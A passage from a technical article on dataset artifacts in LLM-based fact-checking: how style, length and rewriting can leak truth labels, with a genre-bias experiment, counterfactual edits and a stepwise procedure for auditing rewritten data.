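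The difference in quality also remained in G-Defense. With Llama 3.1 as the writer and GPT-4 as the judge, explanations arguing "true" for true claims scored 4.15 for informativeness and 4.33 for soundness, while those arguing "false" scored 3.57 for both. Neither paper tests how well length or style alone would identify the correct side. A developer could check this by training a classifier on only the difference in length between the two explanations, then on other surface features.

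### Giving real news a different style

If a model labels a true text false because of its style, rewriting the text in another style should change the label. Lai tested this on four older language models. The models classified articles from GossipCop, a dataset of mostly entertainment news, without training on it or access to outside evidence.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 mislabeled real entertainment news as fake more often than real hard news, such as reports on politics or crime. The difference was 10.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.8 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned the genre labels, though two people independently labeled a sample of 400 articles as a check.

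Lai then had the real entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news while keeping their main claims. The rewrites produced only limited and inconsistent changes in the models' judgments, so style alone probably didn't cause the difference. A review of the errors suggested that the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify and entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general. Rewriting the style leaves both cues in place.

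Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms, with no detectable loss in its ability to find fake news. The same approach did little for GPT-5.2. Changing the instructions therefore helped DeepSeek-V3.2 more than changing the articles did.

A single rewrite could also hide a real effect of style. A hard-news style might make an article more believable while signs of machine authorship make it less so, and the two effects could cancel out. Comparing the hard-news version with one rewritten back into an entertainment style, as RATE does, would reduce this problem.

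A rewrite intended to be neutral can retain the original cue, as happened with sentiment in the experiments by Wan and colleagues. A developer therefore has to measure the wording again after rewriting, even after requesting neutrality in the prompt.

### Small edits that reverse the label

*Counterfactual editing* changes a text as little as possible while reversing its label. For example, the explanation "Air pressure falls with height, and the boiling point falls with it" becomes false if the second "falls" changes to "rises". The two versions have the same number of words and nearly the same style, so a model has to use their content to tell them apart. The symmetric test set for FEVER applies a similar idea to pairs of claims and evidence.

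Language models can produce such edits in bulk. Reber and colleagues cite work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which the models' edits reversed a classifier's prediction. But a reversed prediction does not prove that the edit changed whether the text is true, because the edit may only have added a word that the classifier associates with the other label.

Edits can also leave obvious traces. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o was supposed to make a negative film review positive. It changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's remark about generously giving the film a 2 instead of a 1. If every original in a dataset were true and every edited version false, a veracity model could learn to detect contradictions like this one.

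A developer can reduce this problem by starting with equal numbers of true and false originals and editing each one to reverse its label. Half of the texts under each label would then be originals and half would be edits. The developer could also edit every text twice and train only on the two edited versions. This removes the difference between edited and unedited text, but a leak will remain if the edits that make texts false are clumsier than those that make them true.

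### Is the rewritten text still true?

Changes that hardly affect a reward model's score can matter a great deal in truthfulness data. In the experiment with vowels, one review began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend", and then to "My ex-girlfriend" when it had to restore the opening consonant. The score moved by no more than 0.1 points, but the first rewrite changed a fact and the second did not correct it.

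Developers therefore need to recheck the truth labels. Human judges disputed roughly 9% of the labels in Wan and colleagues' rewritten news. Some of those disputes may be the judges' mistakes, but a dataset with that many wrong labels would be a poor basis for measuring small improvements.

Automatic checking helps only if the checker is accurate. Bansal and colleagues compared human fact-checks of 400 sentences with those of GPT-4o-mini using web search. The model's verdicts matched the human ones on 80% of the sentences, but it accepted 55 of the 170 that people had marked as incorrect, or about a third. A stronger model should do better. Using a different model from the one that did the rewriting is also safer, because the rewriting model may repeat its own mistakes.

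Human checkers should not know a text's intended label, and the developer should report the check's results separately for true and false texts. If many more false texts fail, discarding them will unbalance the dataset. The remaining false texts may also be the easiest to rewrite, and they could differ from the true ones in length, topic or complexity.

### Testing the rewritten data

A test of rewritten explanations needs some of the originals, so the developer should set aside a balanced sample before rewriting begins. The test can then proceed as follows:

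1. Record which model and prompt produced each text. Check whether this information predicts the label, and whether a classifier can recover it from the text.
2. Measure surface features that the rewriting prompt did not mention. If it asked for equal length and fewer negations, these might include hedging words, sentence length, vocabulary and common openings.
3. Train a new classifier on the explanations without the claims, after masking words that state the verdict. Compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained in the same way on the originals.
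4. Have people check the truth labels of a random sample from each class.
5. Train one veracity model on the originals and another on the rewrites, then test both on the unrewritten texts set aside at the start.

In the third step, a rise in AUC after rewriting is suspicious because rewriting should not add evidence, but a high AUC alone is not. A fall could mean that the leak has shrunk or that the rewriter has removed useful content, so the developer should also read some of the texts whose predictions changed.

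The unrewritten test set still contains the original leak, which gives the model trained on the original explanations an unfair advantage. If explanation length was the problem, the developer should also compare the two models on unrewritten explanations of similar length. A model that does well on rewritten explanations but poorly on these may depend on the rewriter's style, or it may have been trained on too little ordinary writing.

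Reversing the authorship can help tell these two possibilities apart. For the Hindi data, a developer could have GPT-4o-mini rewrite 500 fake-news explanations, using a matching prompt that affirms the news is fake, and leave 500 human-written real-news explanations unchanged. The developer would then mask the stated verdicts in both groups. A model trained to associate machine prose with truth would tend to get both groups wrong, so accuracy well below 50% would be strong evidence that it had learned to recognize the author.
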